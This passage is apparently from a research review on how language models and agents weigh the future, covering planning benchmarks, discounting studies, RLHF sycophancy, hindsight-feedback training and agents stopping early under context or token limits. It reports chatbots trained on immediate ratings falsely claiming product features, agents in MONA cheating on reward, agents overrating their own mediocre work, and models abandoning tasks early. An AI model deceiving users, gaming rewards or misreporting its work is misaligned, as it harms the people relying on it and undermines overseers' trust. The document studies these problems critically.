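| Single step | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% | 59.8% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% | 63.3% |
| Look-ahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% | 66.5% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% | 71.8% |

The trap figures partly reflect how the researchers chose the traps. A move counted as a trap only if it scored well on the single-step rule, so following that rule was bound to lead to many of them. The accuracy figures are fairer. Averaged over four language models and two agent designs, they show a smaller but steady advantage for looking further ahead.

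The researchers then forced the first move. After a correct move, all the rules they compared did about equally well, which suggests that single-step scores were good enough for the rest of the path. After a trap, every rule failed, but this result is less informative because some traps cut off the answer by definition. The questions also needed only a few links, so the first move was a large part of the whole task.

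The 8-billion-parameter Llama model with FLARE beat the much stronger GPT-4o with the single-step rule in five of six comparisons and trailed it by 0.1 points in the sixth. FLARE needs far more computation per decision, but the single-step rule gained almost nothing from a larger computation budget. The same weights therefore produced more or less far-sighted behaviour depending on what the software gave the model to judge. Llama could often recognise a good path once the software had laid it out, but this doesn't show whether it would have generated that path unaided.

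Wang and colleagues conclude more broadly that step-by-step reasoning isn't planning, but this depends on their decision to treat reasoning as the single-step rule. A model that reasons in writing can mention the birthplace before it chooses the link to the director, and its choice then takes a later step into account. Using their Tele-Lens probes, Xu and colleagues found little sign of long plans inside the network before the writing began, but a written plan can guide the next move just as well.

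One of the team's own results also suggests that training can build much of the benefit of planning into the policy. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, an ordinary agent that alternated between reasoning and acting succeeded 61.3% of the time, and adding FLARE raised this to 77.8%. An agent trained by reinforcement learning that wrote out its thinking reached 77.4% without searching over simulated futures.

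FLARE's remaining failures in the question-answering tests were more often loops and stopping too early. Stopping too early might look short-sighted, even though FLARE had already made the agent weigh later steps.

### What the proofs about greedy policies establish

Wang and colleagues also prove that a greedy policy can be arbitrarily bad. Suppose a score ranks move a above move b. They construct a world in which neither move gives an immediate reward, but a leads to a dead end and b leads to a reward of M on the next step. The greedy policy takes a and gets 0 instead of M. Since M can be any positive number, the loss has no upper limit.

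The proof fixes the score first and then designs a world to defeat it. It expressly doesn't assume that the score reflects total future reward. If the score did, it would be 0 for a and M for b, and the greedy policy would choose b. In general, the true long-run value of taking action a in state s, when the action pays r and leads to state s′, is

Q(s, a) = r + max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over the next actions a′. Being greedy with respect to this score is optimal, because each choice keeps the best remaining total within reach.

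The same construction makes wider search fail too. For a beam search that keeps eight paths, the proof uses nine worthless moves with a score of 1 and one valuable move with a score of 0. The search drops the valuable move before its reward appears.

It also defeats look-ahead of any fixed depth shorter than the task. A planner that counts the next k rewards misses one that arrives at step k + 1, and the world can repeat this trick. Over a task of H steps, with a largest single reward of R, the loss can reach at least

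R × ⌊(H − 1)/(k + 1)⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. In a 21-step task, a planner that counts three rewards ahead could miss five rewards of size R. FLARE simulates three steps by default, so it has no general immunity, though its ratings of whole paths may include a guess about what comes after them.

The theorems therefore describe what happens to any decision-maker that relies on a score that omits the relevant future. Only experiments can show whether a language model's own scores omit it. The trap experiment suggests that Llama's scores for links often did. The chess network discussed earlier is a counterexample from another field, since its choices depended on later moves. A language model might also give different scores if the prompt asked how likely each link was to lead to the answer eventually, which would be easy to test.

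### Money now or more money later

Choices about money come closer to measuring time preference itself. The experimenter states both sums and both delays, so the model has nothing to discover and no sequence of moves to plan. Economists often summarise people's answers with a hyperbolic formula,

V = x / (1 + kd)

where V is the present value of receiving x after a delay d, and k measures impatience. Suppose k is 0.013 per day. Then $80 in 60 days is worth about $45 today, and a person would rather have $50 now. If both payments move a year further away, the $80 is worth about $12.30 and the $50 about $8.70, so the same person prefers to wait. A constant discount factor γ can't produce this reversal, because the extra year multiplies both values by the same number.

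Early studies found language models less patient than people. In *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, Goli and Singh (2023) offered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a choice between 1,000 tokens in a month and a larger number later, at implied interest rates from 5% to 200% a year. The largest offer was 27,000 tokens for waiting three more years. GPT-3.5's choices didn't respond to the interest rate. GPT-4's did, but it still discounted the future more steeply than people do.

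Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, gave language models a choice between $1,000 after a delay of one month to 50 years and a smaller sum immediately. They first checked whether each model valued money less the longer the wait and preferred some money to none. Six of nine models failed, and the three that passed all discounted delayed money more steeply than people do.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that language models were three to eight times less impatient than people on a standard questionnaire of 27 money choices. They report values of k, the discount rate for delayed rewards, below 0.005 for the models, compared with about 0.013 for people.

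In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) question whether many models have preferences stable enough to measure. Models that didn't reason before answering often failed basic tests of consistency, such as whether a model that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The researchers therefore fitted preferences only for reasoning models, which were more consistent, but they still report a "limited representation of monetary depreciation".

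| Study | Models | Choices or tests | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goli and Singh | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Tokens in a month, or more tokens up to three years after that | Less patient than people |
| Ross and colleagues | Nine models, of which three passed the check | Up to $1,000 now, or $1,000 after one month to 50 years | Less patient than people |
| Rios-Sialer and colleagues | Small models, including ones with 4 and 8 billion parameters | Questionnaire of 27 choices | More patient than people |
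| Tak and colleagues | Several families, with and without reasoning | Tests of consistent choice | Many non-reasoning models too inconsistent to measure |

These results may not conflict, since the studies used different models and questions. The range of delays alone can change k if the formula doesn't fit. For someone who discounts at a steady 5% a year, a one-year delay gives k = 0.05 per year, but a 50-year delay gives k = 0.21. Ross and colleagues used delays of up to 50 years, while the longest delay in the 27-item questionnaire is around six months. The studies also took their human comparisons from different sources.

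The wording of the prompt can also change the answer. Goli and Singh first told the models not to explain their choices. When they instead asked GPT-4 to think step by step, it became more patient, but was still less patient than people. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that written reasoning made a 4-billion-parameter model more biased towards the present and an 8-billion-parameter model more patient. Goli and Singh also found that both GPT models were more patient in languages such as German and Mandarin, which don't require a special verb form for the future.

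It is also unclear whose preference the answers express. A language model has no use for $1,000, so it may be imitating a survey participant, giving financial advice or calculating an expected return. Ross and colleagues found that GPT-4 answered questions about gambles differently when it advised a person of a given age than when it played that person. They didn't run this test on questions about delayed rewards, but those answers could change too.

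So no single value of k describes all language models, and nobody has shown that a model's k for money predicts how it repairs code. Results also depend on model strength. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave 30 models the investment choices with deadlines that the small Qwen model had handled badly. Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and o3 chose sensibly in 95% to 100% of cases, though the smaller Claude models used a simple rule that failed at longer horizons.

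### Locating a time preference inside a model

Rios-Sialer and colleagues traced the small Qwen model's time preference to layers 17 to 35. Their main causal test, activation patching, starts with two prompts that lead to different choices. They copied one component's activity from the first run into the second and checked whether the choice changed. They also used gradients to estimate each component's influence and trained probes to decode the preference from hidden states. The attention component in layer 24 had the largest effect.

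The model represented time horizons in order, from seconds to centuries. At the boundary between the user's message and the model's reply, this range became a clear split between short-term and long-term choices, so the model had in effect chosen before it began writing its answer.

Adding a vector shifted the preference most effectively at layers 19 to 22, although a probe read the preference most accurately at layer 26, with 99.2% accuracy. This is possibly because the choice is largely determined by layer 26, so a change there comes too late. In open-ended answers, pushing one way produced advice about dealing with urgent problems first, and pushing the other way produced advice about strategy. The text got worse at the highest strength tested.

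Probes on layers 19 to 31 could also read how reliable a chain of reasoning had been so far, with at least 95% accuracy. That is unrelated to time preference, so the region isn't devoted to time preference alone. The same model ignored the deadlines, so a clear internal representation doesn't guarantee sensible behaviour.

These measurements don't show where the preference came from. The Qwen model is distilled, meaning it was trained using a larger model's output. Its patience could come from human writing, the larger model's answers or the rewards used to train either model. Repeating the measurements on copies saved at different stages of training would show when the preference appeared. Finding the cause would require changing the training text or the rewards and training the model again.

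## Does feedback given within one conversation favour short-term satisfaction?

A common complaint about RLHF is that people rate a reply before they know what it will lead to, so the model learns to please them immediately. Two teams have run experiments relevant to this complaint, retraining AI assistants with feedback that takes more of the future into account.

### From a rating to a reward

Suppose a shopper needs an 8K television and asks a shop's chatbot for the cheapest one. The $1,000 set doesn't have 8K and the $1,400 set does, but the shopper can't see the specifications. The chatbot can honestly recommend the $1,400 set or confidently claim that the $1,000 set has 8K.

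To collect training data, the company shows raters both answers and asks which is better. The raters haven't seen the specifications either, and an 8K set for $1,000 sounds like the better deal. Suppose 70% of them choose the false answer.

The company then trains a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score r. A common method assumes that the chance of raters preferring answer A to answer B is

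P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A 70% preference for the false answer therefore becomes a gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points, in its favour. The reward model has learned the raters' opinion correctly, but its data would be the same whether or not the television had 8K.

Finally, reinforcement learning trains the chatbot to score well, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the standard formula for the ideal result, in which an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β measures how hard training pushes towards reward. If the original chatbot gave the false answer 20% of the time and the honest one otherwise, how often the trained chatbot gives the false answer depends heavily on when the raters are asked.

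| | Rated on the spot | Rated after delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who prefer the false answer | 70% | 5% |
| Reward gap in its favour | 0.85 | −2.94 |
| How often the chatbot gives it before training | 20% | 20% |
| After training with β = 1 | 37% | 1% |
| After training with β = 3 | 76% | Under 0.01% |

A moderate preference among raters can thus become the chatbot's usual behaviour. Shapira and colleagues study this effect for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's belief even when it is wrong. They prove that light training increases sycophancy if answers that agree with the user get a higher average reward than answers that correct the user. Under heavier training, a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can have the same effect, even if the average favours correction. Training cannot amplify a wrong answer that the model never gives in the first place. In their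 computational experiments, reward gaps were common and behaviour drifted in every configuration they tried.

This mathematics doesn't involve time. Raters may favour agreement because they can't foresee the consequences, but they may also share the user's mistake or like being agreed with. Delaying their feedback helps only if something corrects them in the meantime. Someone who buys a television without 8K will find out that it lacks it, but someone with a false belief about medieval history will probably still hold it a month later.

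### Feedback with hindsight

Right after the conversation, a rater who cares whether the television works can only guess, based mostly on what the chatbot has just told them. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) builds its argument on this problem. It defines the user's utility as the discounted return from what happens after the conversation, so an immediate rating reflects the utility the user expects. The chatbot can raise that expectation by giving good advice or by making the user too optimistic, and RLHF rewards both.

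One remedy, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, has a language model simulate what happens next before the chatbot is rated. For example, a simulated customer buys a television, learns whether it has 8K, and only then rates the chatbot. The designers can leave the conversation out of the simulator's prompt so that the chatbot can't raise its rating by distorting the predicted outcome, though the prediction may still be wrong for other reasons.

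Liang and colleagues also prove that longer simulations bring the feedback closer to the user's full utility. After N steps of hindsight, the error in comparing two chatbots is at most γ^(N+1)/(1−γ) times the range of possible rewards. With γ = 0.9, that limit is 9 times the range at N = 0, about 1.1 times at N = 20 and 0.05 times at N = 50.

In MONA, by contrast, the overseer did not see outcomes. The agents could cheat by manipulating the outcome that earned reward, whereas a shop's chatbot can more easily manipulate the customer's forecast. Which kind of feedback is safer therefore depends on what the model can influence.

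The team tested the method on advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, the chatbot could see the prices and eight features of three products. The customer needed one particular feature and had to ask the chatbot about the products. Llama-3.1-70B played the customer, judged the conversations and simulated the outcomes. The researchers used 10,000 of its comparisons per task to train much smaller chatbots. The researchers scored true utility as 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the customer bought a product without the required feature. If the product had the feature, the score was the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid.

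The table shows results for Llama-2-7B under PPO and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model. With "partial hindsight", the customer learned only whether the product it bought met the requirement.

| Method | Feedback | Satisfaction, from −1 to 1 | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
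| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

An average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something without the feature they needed, yet they were almost perfectly satisfied when they left the shop. During training on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose while utility fell. The same happened with restaurants and courses. The simulator didn't have to be very good. PPO still reached a utility of 0.12 when the team used the small chatbot's own model as the simulator.

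The researchers then tested two Llama-3-8B chatbots, trained with DPO, on 200 people. Each person used one chatbot in one shopping scenario, chose what to ask about and received a reply the model had generated in advance. Participants rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement, and buyers could then keep or return the product.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
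|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that saw only the first rating would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot. However, the participants weren't spending their own money. The session also took only about five minutes, so "long-term satisfaction" here means satisfaction a moment later.

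### What changed along with the horizon

Hindsight gave the judge more information as well as a later view. The immediate judge could not check whether the television had 8K, but the later judge found out. A judge who could read the product table during the conversation might catch the false claim at once, without simulating the future. Training a chatbot with such a judge would show how much of the improvement comes from the longer horizon and how much from better information.

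If raters lack facts that already exist, a company can give them better tools. But the facts needed to judge career advice may not exist for years, so getting better information would also mean evaluating the advice over a longer period.

Using a language model as the judge adds some uncertainty. Liang and colleagues compared its preferences with the majority view of 30 people in each of ten scenarios and found a match every time. But ten scenarios is a small sample, and a judge that agreed with people 75% of the time would still get all ten right about once in eighteen attempts.

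One published failure also shows a gap in the feedback. A customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, which both a $950 model and a $770 model had. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight told the customer that only the $950 model qualified. The customer bought it, and the hindsight feedback showed no problem, because the dishwasher did have adjustable racks. The feedback covered what happened after the purchase but not the cheaper model the customer could have bought instead.

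### A question now for a better answer later

An assistant can also do badly by answering too soon. Suppose a user asks for a program but leaves out an important detail. If the assistant guesses, it has a 30% chance of writing the right program, but if it asks, it has an 80% chance on the next turn. A reward that counts only the current reply gives the guess 0.3 on average and the question 0, because a question contains no program to score. If the reward also counts the next turn, the question averages 0.8, minus a small penalty for the longer conversation. The guess may also score higher if the user corrects it.

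Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, built a training method around this idea. They score a reply m at turn j by simulating how the conversation might continue and averaging the results:

reward(m_j) = E[R(conversation up to turn j, plus up to w simulated turns)]

R = task score − min(λ × tokens, 1) + engagement score

The task score measures whether the user got a correct or suitable result. The middle term penalises long conversations, with λ setting the penalty per token. A language model gives the engagement score. GPT-4o-mini plays the user. The team gave it the goal but instructed it to start with a vague request, as real users often do. For the main training runs, the team simulated three continuations of each reply, looking up to two turns ahead (w = 2).

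The most useful test of the horizon used a document-editing task. The researchers kept the components of the reward the same and set the look-ahead window, w, to 0, 1, 2 or 3. The versions with look-ahead produced better documents, used fewer tokens and scored higher on interactivity than the version with w = 0. Longer windows generally helped more, though the researchers judged that w = 2 best balanced benefit and cost.

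This comparison comes closer than the hindsight study to isolating the horizon, but each extra turn also lets the simulated user reveal more about the goal and makes each reply take more computation to score. Looking ahead is worthwhile partly because the user can answer questions, so the extra information is hard to separate from the horizon here. The effect of the extra computation would be easier to test, for instance by giving the w = 0 version more training.

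The team also scored two replies to a request for a program that splits a text file into words. One reply supplied code at once, with unrequested steps such as removing common words. The other asked about the user's preferences. A language model that judged only helpfulness rated the reply with code higher, even though the code was wrong. The multi-turn reward strongly favoured the question, especially when the reward covered two or three further turns.

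The main results compare the trained model with the original Llama-3.1-8B, with and without a prompt telling it to ask questions. Neither baseline received equivalent training on the next turn alone.

| Measure | Original model | Prompted to ask questions | Multi-turn training (online DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the target document (BLEU) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programs that passed their tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
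| Correct maths answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Thousands of tokens per maths conversation | 3.40 | 2.90 | 2.37 |

These gains could come partly from extra training of any kind. The same limitation applies to a study of 201 people who wrote documents with one of the three assistants. People who used the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied and took 10.4% less time than those who used the original, but no participant used a model given next-turn training.

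Asking more questions also has a drawback. On questions it hadn't trained on, the model asked for clarification in 53% of ambiguous cases, compared with 16% for the original model. But it answered only 72% of clear questions directly, down from 90%. Some participants in the writing study also complained about having to repeat information.

Both experiments changed how ordinary language models behaved without changing their architecture. The feedback therefore explains a good part of why the models trained on immediate ratings misled customers, and probably why ordinary assistants guess when they should ask. But the longer-term feedback covered only one purchase in one study and at most three more turns in the other, so the results don't show that similar training would work for consequences that take years to appear.

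### What users approve of in practice

Evidence from real conversations is more realistic but less controlled. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for those that might leave users with distorted beliefs, or with judgements and actions that didn't fit their own values. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. Severe cases of the most common kind, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

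In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and later regretted it, saying things such as "I should have listened to my own intuition". A company that trained on those thumbs-up ratings could reward advice that users would later reject.

The data can't show how often this happens. People who click a thumbs-up are not a random sample, and they may not be the people who felt regret. Sharma and colleagues also point out that the ratings might reflect a lasting wish to let someone else decide, in which case users would give the same rating a month later.

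The best-known case of short-term approval going wrong is an update to GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users had in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trained its models with reinforcement learning on a mixture of reward signals, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users liked the answers. For this update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own.

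OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company thinks the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data probably amplified the shift, because user feedback can favour agreeable answers. Memory made the problem worse in some cases, although OpenAI had no evidence that it increased sycophancy generally.

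OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. The model did well on the standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned with tone and style. OpenAI gave the favourable numbers more weight than the testers' impressions and released the model.

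The user trial was a poor check on the new reward because both relied on similar evidence. OpenAI's trials track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. If training makes a model more flattering and this raises approval, a trial that measures approval will tend to show an improvement.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model) to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company later promised to test for sycophancy before releases and said it could block a launch over concerns about behaviour even when user trials look good.

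OpenAI wrote in an earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". That may be right, but the episode can't establish it, because the update combined several changes, no version differed only in the thumbs signal, and outsiders have only the company's explanation. To test that explanation, OpenAI would have to retrain the update with and without the signal.

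The case shows that a model can do well on approval and usage measures while getting worse in a way its developer considers serious. It is less clear that a short horizon was to blame. OpenAI recognised the problem within a weekend, partly from user feedback, so the warning signs appeared quickly. A direct test for flattery might have caught it before release without following users for longer.

### The case for longer-term feedback

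In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) use "alignment myopia" to mean a narrow focus on users' immediate preferences that neglects later consequences. They describe possible long-term harms to people's thinking, relationships, emotional life and sense of agency. For example, an assistant that writes a student's essay may get a good rating because it saves effort, even though the student learns less.

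Denton and colleagues review existing research and report no new experiment. Much of that research is about the effects of using AI rather than the effects of training it on short-term feedback. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists, in which early productivity gains came with a gradual loss of expertise. Even an honest assistant might cause the same loss if the specialists stopped practising. They acknowledge that training methods aren't the only cause of the risks they describe, and they also cite evidence of benefits, including less chronic loneliness among some users of AI companions.

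Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), arguing in *Position* for assistants that serve people's well-being, give an example that fits the training explanation better. Someone repeatedly asks an assistant about a romantic partner's ambiguous messages, and each time the assistant replies that the partner is probably just busy. Each reply may be reasonable on its own, but over several weeks they could keep the user from facing the state of the relationship. A system that rates each reply separately would never penalise them.

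Anderson and colleagues cite studies in which sycophantic models made users more dependent and less inclined to help others. These studies support the claim that flattery does harm, but they don't compare models trained over different horizons. The link to short-term training therefore still rests on the argument about ratings and on experiments like the two above. Reports of users becoming delusional over days of conversation with a chatbot are troubling, but they are individual cases.

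A practical reason for using immediate ratings is that delayed outcomes are hard to learn from. Suppose one style of advice reduces the share of users with regrets after a month from 20% to 19%. By the usual statistical standards, a company would need follow-up answers from about 25,000 users of each style to detect this reliably, and it would have to contact more than that because many won't reply. If 60% of immediate ratings were favourable for one style and 50% for the other, it would need fewer than 400 ratings of each.

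Anderson and colleagues suggest three ways round this. The one that takes the least work is to score each reply for features that psychologists associate with good outcomes, such as offering comfort without endorsing a doubtful belief. A company could also train a model to predict how a conversation will turn out, then use its predictions as rewards before the outcome is known. The option that takes the most work is to collect the outcomes and compare whole conversations directly. The first two methods bring back the problem of judging a forecast, because someone still has to check that the features or predictions match what happens to people.

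### More time on the wrong measure

Recommender systems, which choose what people see on video sites and social networks, have already been through a version of this change. Early systems aimed for clicks, views and likes. Denton and colleagues recount how researchers and companies came to see that these measures often diverged from users' longer-term interests, and moved towards "long-term value". In practice, that mostly meant whether people kept using the service. The new measures often failed to address problems like addiction and weakened relationships, and sometimes made them worse.

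For example, two people might ask a chatbot for help with poor sleep. One gets good advice, sleeps better within a week and stops using it. The other gets soothing conversation every night and returns for 90 days without sleeping any better. The two conversations may look equally successful after one day, but the unhelpful one looks far better when success is measured by use over 90 days. In this case, a longer horizon makes a harmless measure reward the wrong behaviour.

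After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI planned to give more weight to "long-term user satisfaction". Whether that would help depends on how the company measures satisfaction. It could expose flattery by asking people a month later whether the advice worked, but counting how many still use ChatGPT could reward flattery. Anderson and colleagues warn that usage-based pricing and targets for keeping customers encourage companies to use the second measure.

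### Who decides what is good for the user

A better measure needs some view of what counts as a good outcome. Shopping is an easy case, because the customer has already said the television must have 8K. But if someone wants comfort after a bad day and the assistant decides criticism would do more good, the company behind it is putting its own judgement above the user's. Denton and colleagues note that ideas of well-being differ between people and cultures, so no single standard would suit everyone.

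Anderson and colleagues propose an optional mode aimed at long-term well-being, in which users could ask the assistant to carry out requests, think a problem through with them or act as a coach. When the assistant disagreed, it would briefly explain why, and the user could overrule it. They concede that defaults and labels would still influence what people choose. Users who have come to rely on flattery may also be the least likely to choose a coach.

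Asking users to judge the outcome themselves later, as in the hindsight study, avoids some of this difficulty, because no outsider has to decide what was good for them. This works well for a television, because its resolution doesn't depend on what the chatbot said. But months of conversation can change the person who gives the later rating. For example, if an assistant gradually persuaded someone to drop their friends, that person might sincerely report no regrets.

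## How much of the behaviour comes from limits set at deployment?

Training sets a model's weights, but whoever runs the model decides how much text it can see, how long it can work and what makes it stop. These choices can change how far ahead the model looks when it acts, even with the same weights. FLARE did this by having a model compare simulated paths before each move.

Suppose a coding agent can repair a fault properly or patch over it. The repair is worth 10 points and takes between 20,000 and 60,000 tokens, with every amount in that range equally likely. The patch is worth 4 points and takes very few tokens. If the agent runs out of tokens before finishing the repair, it gets nothing. With 50,000 tokens left, the repair has a 75% chance of finishing and averages 7.5 points, so the agent should attempt it. With 30,000 left, the repair averages only 2.5 points, so the patch is better.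 The patch becomes the better choice below 36,000 tokens, even though the agent's goal hasn't changed.

An agent that wrongly believes it has 30,000 tokens left will also choose the patch. Someone who knows the agent has 150,000 left will probably call it short-sighted.

| Limit | What the model sees | Why ending early can make sense |
|---|---|---|
| Limited context | Only the text that still fits | A large job might not fit, and half of it may be useless |
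| No memory between sessions | Whatever files and notes earlier sessions left | If the notes don't list the remaining work, the job looks finished |
| Token or time budget | A countdown, if the software shows one | A small finished job can be worth more than a large broken one |
| Instruction to be brief | The instruction | Someone asked for a short answer |
| Outside stopping rule | Often nothing until the run ends | The model never decided to stop |
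| One step at a time | The current step, perhaps with a summary of the rest | The instructions leave later steps to somebody else |

### Context, memory and single steps

The context window is all the text a model can refer to at once, including the reply it is writing. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* gives a limit of a million tokens for its recent models and 200,000 for older ones. It also states that accuracy and recall get worse as the window fills, so an agent can have good reason to finish well before the window is full.

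A job that outgrows the context window has to continue in some other form, often a new session. Fode's *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents* summarises a November 2025 Anthropic post on what went wrong when each session started with no memory of the last. Some agents tried to build everything at once and ran out of context partway, leaving broken code and no notes. In other cases, an agent in a later session saw the existing progress and declared the whole project finished. This may reflect missing information rather than eagerness to stop, since an abandoned project can look a lot like a complete one from its files alone. Anthropic's remedy was to have the first session write a list of tasks and set up the project, and to have later sessions add one feature at a time.

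Working on one feature at a time has its own drawback, because an agent adding the third feature has no instruction to prepare for the tenth. Anthropic later addressed this by giving planning to a separate agent. Prithvi Rajasekaran, an engineer at Anthropic, described the result in March 2026. A planner expanded a one-sentence request for a program to make retro video games into a specification with 16 features, a second agent built them in stages, and a third tested each stage. The game worked in this version, whereas a single agent with the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, produced a game in which nothing responded to the controls.

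This was one comparison, and the three-agent version cost over 20 times as much, so the extra computation may explain a good part of the difference. But the planner seems to have had a separate effect, because without it the building agent started without a specification and produced a less ambitious program. The model could evidently write a longer plan when the software made planning a separate task.

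Rajasekaran also found that agents tended to praise their own work, even when a person could see it was mediocre. An agent that rates its work as good has no reason to keep improving it, however much weight it gives to the long run.

### Budgets and stopping rules

A developer can give some newer Claude models a token budget for an entire job, and the model sees a running countdown of the tokens left. According to Anthropic's *Task budgets*, the budget is advisory, and a separate hard limit cuts off any single reply that grows too long. If the budget is clearly too small, such as 20,000 tokens for several hours of coding, the model may refuse the job, reduce its scope or stop with a partial result. The documentation tells developers who see unexpected refusals or early stops to raise the budget before adjusting anything else.

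The developer can't see the countdown of remaining tokens, and a counting mistake can make it wrong. If the developer's software resends the whole conversation at every turn and also subtracts the tokens already used from the budget, the countdown falls too fast and the model stops with tokens left. A developer who reads the transcript will see an agent that quit early for no apparent reason, and might easily blame the model's weights.

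An instruction to be brief affects the answer more directly. If a company's standing instructions require short answers, a model may recommend a database but leave out what will happen when the data grows tenfold. Asking the same question without the instruction would show whether the model failed to consider the growth or just left it out of the answer.

Bernstein's *Task budgets countdown*, the documentation for an open-source scaffold, explains that without a countdown a model cannot know that the software is about to end its run. It may start on another file moments before the cut-off. Bernstein therefore starts each message with a line showing the tokens, money and steps that remain. Anthropic offers a spending cap that pauses the agent instead of ending its run. The agent's files and conversation stay intact, so work continues when somebody raises the cap. Until then, the paused job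 could look like one the agent had abandoned.

### Agents that hurry to finish

The best-known case of an agent reacting to its own limits is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. Cognition had to rework its coding agent, Devin, for the new model. *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that the model took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it estimated that its context was nearly full, even with plenty of room left. Cognition called this "context anxiety". The model also wrote more notes to itself as the limit approached, and sometimes spent more tokens on summaries than on the problem.

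Cognition first told the model at the start of the prompt not to finish early, and when that wasn't enough, repeated the instruction at the end. The team also switched on a version of the model with a million-token window but capped its use at 200,000 tokens. With that change, the model behaved normally.

This is informative because the apparent space changed while the weights and the usable space stayed the same. The model could have detected the change because, according to Anthropic's documentation, Sonnet 4.5 receives the size of its window at the start and the number of tokens remaining after each tool call. After 150,000 tokens, that number would be 50,000 with a 200,000-token window and presumably 850,000 with a million-token window. Cognition also found that the model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and the reason for this is less clear.

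Anthropic's engineers saw the same hurried endings. They first tried compaction, in which the software summarises the earlier part of a conversation so that the agent can carry on. This wasn't enough with Sonnet 4.5, so they cleared the context and started a fresh agent with a written handover. That solved the problem but made the system slower, more complicated and more expensive to run.

The need for these resets disappeared with the next model. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says that the behaviour "was gone" when the company used the same scaffold with Claude Opus 4.5, while Rajasekaran says more cautiously that the new model largely removed it. This suggests that the weights were responsible, but the change of model may also have removed the automatic token counts that Sonnet 4.5 had been reacting to. According to the documentation, only Sonnet 4.5 and the smaller Haiku 4.5 receive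 these counts, though this may not have been true when Anthropic made the comparison. Showing Opus 4.5 the same counts, or hiding them from Sonnet 4.5, would help to separate the two explanations.

These are developers' observations about their own products, not controlled studies. Neither company says how often the agents stopped early, before or after its changes.

### A simulated company over 500 days

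*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) measures long-range behaviour more systematically by having language models run an imaginary software company for 500 simulated days. The company starts with no customers and $1 million, and the score is the cash it holds at the end. The run ends early if the cash falls below zero. The model sets prices, buys advertising, funds research and negotiates with large customers. It has to infer what customers want and how satisfied they are from sales records and complaints. Many costs are immediate, but the income they produce can take weeks to arrive.

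Chen and colleagues ran each of 16 models three times. The table shows some of the results, along with those of a simple program that followed fixed rules and used no language model.

| Player | Cash at the end of the best run | Bankruptcies in three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | $15.8 million | Not reported |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 |
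| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $0.37 million | 0 |
| Grok 4.20 | None | 3 |

Only the three strongest models ever finished with more money than they started with. The comparison with the rule-based program is a little unfair to the models, since the researchers tried many settings for its rules and reported the best one. Luck also mattered a great deal, as GPT-5.6 Sol earned $11.3 million in one run and went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two.

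On day 469, Fable 5 wrote a forecast in which weekly spending on operations fell from $35,000 to $7,000 over the last five weeks. Such cuts would look reckless in a real company, but customer payments after day 500 don't count towards the score, so the instructions reward running the company down near the end. That cutoff is a weaker excuse for Opus 4.8, which had lost every customer around the middle of its best run.

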